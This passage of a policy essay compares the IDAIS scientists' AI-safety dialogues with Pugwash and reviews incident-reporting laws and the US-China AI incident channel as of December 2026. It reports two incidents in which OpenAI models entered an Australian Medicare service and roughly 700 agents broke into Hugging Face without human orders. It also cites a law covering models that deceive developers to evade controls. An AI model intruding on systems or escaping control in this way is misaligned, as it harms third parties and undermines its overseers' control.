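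Shared membership shows that these scientists can get a hearing, but the fame that made them useful to IDAIS also explains why governments invited them. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists in his field, Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and few people of their standing study these risks. The accounts of these bodies contain no stronger evidence of influence, such as an official who changed position after an IDAIS briefing or a draft law with wording that first appeared in a consensus statement.

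### The Pugwash comparison

Gardels likens IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. He credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and several later agreements, but does not explain how. The test ban is a useful case because historians can follow one of the scientists' proposals into the official negotiations. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is a standard account of such contacts.

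The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests since 1958. Underground explosions were the main obstacle, because distant instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but Soviet leaders regarded inspections as a cover for spying. In September 1962, at an unofficial Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations. The host country could not tamper with these "black boxes" undetected, and their records would reduce the need for inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December, when he wrote to John F. Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

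The American government had asked for at least eight inspections a year and would not go below seven, partly because the Senate would have to approve any treaty. But the Cuban missile crisis had made both leaders keener on an agreement, and radioactive fallout alarmed many people. In August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. By leaving out underground tests, they avoided the political dispute over inspections and had no need of the sealed stations, which the scientists had proposed as a technical way to narrow it.

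The political scientist Emanuel Adler described a slower form of influence in a 1992 article on nuclear arms control. In his account, American experts developed the main ideas at home and persuaded their own government. The ideas then spread to the Soviet side, partly through meetings such as Pugwash, and contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. On that timescale, two years is too soon to call Venice a failure. Adler's account also suggests that scientists need influence at home before an international meeting can achieve much. He has since signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

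The IDAIS scientists face a harder problem than Pugwash did in several ways. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but a training run produces no comparable signal of what a model can do. Companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments owned the bombs, so a state must first find out what its own developers are doing. Pugwash also had closer links to the US government. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow conference in 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser the following year. Sheehan cites another Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations because it wanted even its rival's weapons to be safe. He wrote in 2024 that AI safety had no similar technology to share.

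The Venice signatories wrote that trusted verification had helped states reach agreements despite geopolitical tension. The 1963 test ban treaty shows that states can also start with the measures that need the least new verification. Exchanging warnings about AI incidents may be one such measure. A closer precedent for it is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 looks more like that hotline than like the test ban.

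### Objections to scientists' dialogues

One objection to IDAIS is that its participants cannot deliver what they sign. The head of Zhipu AI, for example, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that more than a year later, none of the Chinese companies that signed those commitments had fulfilled them, and it calls compliance elsewhere "patchy". DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not join a later round of domestic pledges.

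Defenders can fairly reply that Track II participants never had the power to commit anyone, and that their job is to have a workable proposal ready when officials want one, as the Pugwash scientists did in 1962. But Khrushchev and Kennedy were already negotiating a test ban then. In September 2024 Washington and Beijing had held only one round of talks on AI, and neither had proposed anything like the Venice agreement for scientists to improve.

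Chinese participants may also be unable to depart from their government's position. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly how the Chinese safety association relates to the state. Chinese officials have often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, so a call for cooperation despite rivalry suits them.

The Chinese participants' record suggests they are more independent of Beijing than this implies. Yao was raising safety in public talks from about 2020, when the party's language about "controllable" AI seemed to concern national security and sovereign control. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Yao argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety, while Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, so Chinese scientists could evidently disagree about this in public. There may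 still be limits on what they can sign, but if so, their signatures give foreign governments some idea of what Beijing will tolerate.

The objection about vague wording is harder to answer. Important signatories can hold out for softer wording, which may be how the Venice statement lost its figure of one third for safety research. Even when a statement includes numbers, they may differ between language versions. In the English text of the London statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

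IDAIS can be more specific when its subject is narrow. The London signatories named particular defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the Beijing group agreed on five red lines. The Venice group might have been similarly specific about emergencies, without unanimity, by publishing two or three rival versions of the rules it left out and naming who preferred each. Officials would have learned more from those versions than from a statement that everyone could sign.

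## What governments had built by December 2026

The Venice signatories had asked for national authorities first because the rest of their plan depends on them. In November 2024, two months after the statement, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Like the international body the signatories wanted, the network brought national institutions together. But its members met to compare methods of testing models and had no say over one another's regulations, and China was not a member.

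### The safety institutes and the registers

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would test models under voluntary agreements with companies and assess foreign systems. Lutnick also wanted it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, an aim that is hard to reconcile with the Venice proposal that authorities audit each other's rules.

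Both institutes kept testing for dangerous capabilities after changing their names, so each could still notice some of the dangers the Venice group had in mind. Neither gained the power to make a company register a model, report an incident or shut a system down.

The United States moved away from registration. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations, and in September 2024, a few days before the Venice statement came out, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

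The European Union kept its register and China has one too, but neither was designed to inform foreign governments. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and then file their generative AI services with its internet regulator. The Chinese system mainly regulates what services may tell the public, and it does not cover models that companies use only in-house.

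### Laws on reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The 24-hour limit for imminent danger to life is an exception to this. The law, as enacted, covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
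- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and its officials may forward reports to the federal government. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

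The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. Developers that have not signed the code must still obey the Act, but these deadlines don't bind them. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

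China has the shortest reporting deadlines. Under cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report a serious enough incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one. But the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so a hospital would have to report a model that broke into its computers. The rules would probably not cover a model that deceived its developers in a laboratory without damaging any network.

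All these laws are closer to the Venice proposal than anything that existed in September 2024, but none requires a government to warn a country outside its own system.

### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government had learned of the breach only in September.

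A Venice-style agreement was meant for cases like this, where the developer is in one country and the victim is in another. OpenAI would have told an American authority, which would have told its Australian counterpart. But Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, and without an agreed definition of an incident, an American official could have decided not to report it for the same reason. An agreement would have shortened the delay only if it had made unauthorised entry reportable even when it did little damage.

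In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In this case, the Venice tripwires would have mattered more than the reporting chain. An attack that no human ordered is an obvious candidate for a tripwire, but officials using the wording of the Beijing red line on cyberattacks would have had to add up the damage before they knew whether the attack had crossed it. The Venice provision for automatic shutdown does not fit neatly either, because it covers what people do with a model, and these agents got out by themselves.

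Existing law would have done little better. SB 53's rule on loss of control would not have applied, because nobody was injured in either case. Its rule on deception might have covered the Hugging Face attack, if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the state accepted that this raised the risk of catastrophe. Europe's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches seems more likely to apply, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a model that a company is still testing in another country.

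### The incident channel between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 without formalising it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed. The United States had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how this would work.

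Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This does not count the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The new arrangement put AI on the agenda of senior officials who already met regularly, but it also means that a breakdown over tariffs could halt the AI talks.

In announcing the outcome of Xi's state visit, the US and Chinese governments each said they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House released its statement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The two versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI,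 and expected the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had said what would count as an incident or what a notification would contain. The Venice signatories had left the same gaps two years earlier.

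Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises. Sun thought it needed designated contacts, emergency procedures and a shared way of classifying incidents, but not strategic trust, because each side need only accept that it is vulnerable too. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, agreed that the channel was readily achievable but doubted that the two governments would use it effectively. Crisis communication between them failed in 1999, when US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

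Chinese negotiators had apparently put off the details for lack of time, as they told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. In early October the account published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which proposed that the November talks settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country fails to report. The list is good and more exact than the Venice statement, but the governments had not agreed to it.

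In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would go beyond incident alerts to matters covered by the Venice safety framework. China's public summary did not include the exchange, according to EconoTimes. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, although in September he had called it established.

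A week later, on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That danger is greatest for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If the target had been Chinese servers, the Chinese government would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that no American had ordered the attack.

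### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, the last day of the two-day Asia-Pacific summit, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the incident channel.

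BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement could prevent some disasters if both armed forces keep to it, but it would not help an official who has to report a civilian model that has escaped.

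There appears to be no public report of a separate dialogue session in November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The lack of a report is more significant because the same governments did publicise their new Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. They may have met privately on AI, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. By early December they had announced no triggers, staff or deadlines. Trump and Xi next expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

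Abiri also pointed out that an incident channel, however good its rules, works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri therefore wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Where the idea of the channel came from

The channel resembles the Venice proposal for reporting between authorities, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the Cold War made hotlines a familiar idea. The published wordings of 25 and 26 September credit no outside group. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to core participants in US-China Track II talks, but did not identify the talks or say that the participants had proposed the channel. Fu Ying, a Venice signatory, was the founding chair of Sun's research centre at Tsinghua. This places Sun close to the IDAIS circle, but Sun was commenting on an American proposal and did not claim a part in it.

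In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan offers a rival explanation with a similar weakness. Wang traces the channel to an American military scare that CNN reported on 18 September. An analyst's AI chatbot had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and US forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst stopped the operation. Bessent made the proposal two days after the report. But Wang relies on the order of events, acknowledges that neither government has linked them, and does not explain why the leaders had been discussing AI talks since May. The officials who drafted the proposal have given no account of its origin, which remains unknown.

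### Wider appeals in autumn 2026

The bilateral channel would leave out every other country, including Australia. On 13 October about 400 scientists published an open letter asking for an international body with standards for containing AI systems and a registry of incidents. The request for a registry renews one made at Ditchley and Venice, while the containment standards are a more direct response to the summer's escapes.

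Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has long doubted that AI threatens humanity, replied that the incidents were engineering failures. He may well be right, but that is a poor argument against the registry. Aviation authorities collect reports of engineering failures so that other airlines can avoid them. It is a better argument against the claim that the incidents call for a new international body, since ordinary security work by the developer might have prevented them. The EU responded that its existing law suffices. That law does already impose much of the reporting duty on companies that sell models in Europe, but it cannot make the United States warn Australia or give China a reason to share what it knows.

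Governments and companies also made promises that nobody can enforce. The White House accord of September was voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call is the closest multilateral text since Venice to the proposed emergency preparedness agreement, and it has the advantage that developers signed it alongside states.

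Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot make governments negotiate one.

### The proposal and the official arrangements compared

| Part of the Venice proposal | In place by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | EU AI Office with power to fine; Chinese regulators; British and American testing institutes | A US federal body with power over developers |
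| International body | A network of testing institutes, without China | Any body that audits national rules or coordinates emergencies |
| Registration | EU notification above 10^25 operations; Chinese filing of public services | A US federal register; exchange between governments |
| Incident reporting | Duties in California, the EU and China; a US-China channel agreed in principle; voluntary alerts under the Paris Call | A shared definition, and a binding duty to warn other countries |
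| Tripwires | Thresholds in companies' own safety policies | Any sign that governments have jointly agreed to act on |
| Contingency plans | Chinese guidelines on AI emergencies, with little on frontier risks | A joint plan, named contacts and time limits |
| Enforcement | Fines in the EU and California | Any penalty for a state that stays silent |
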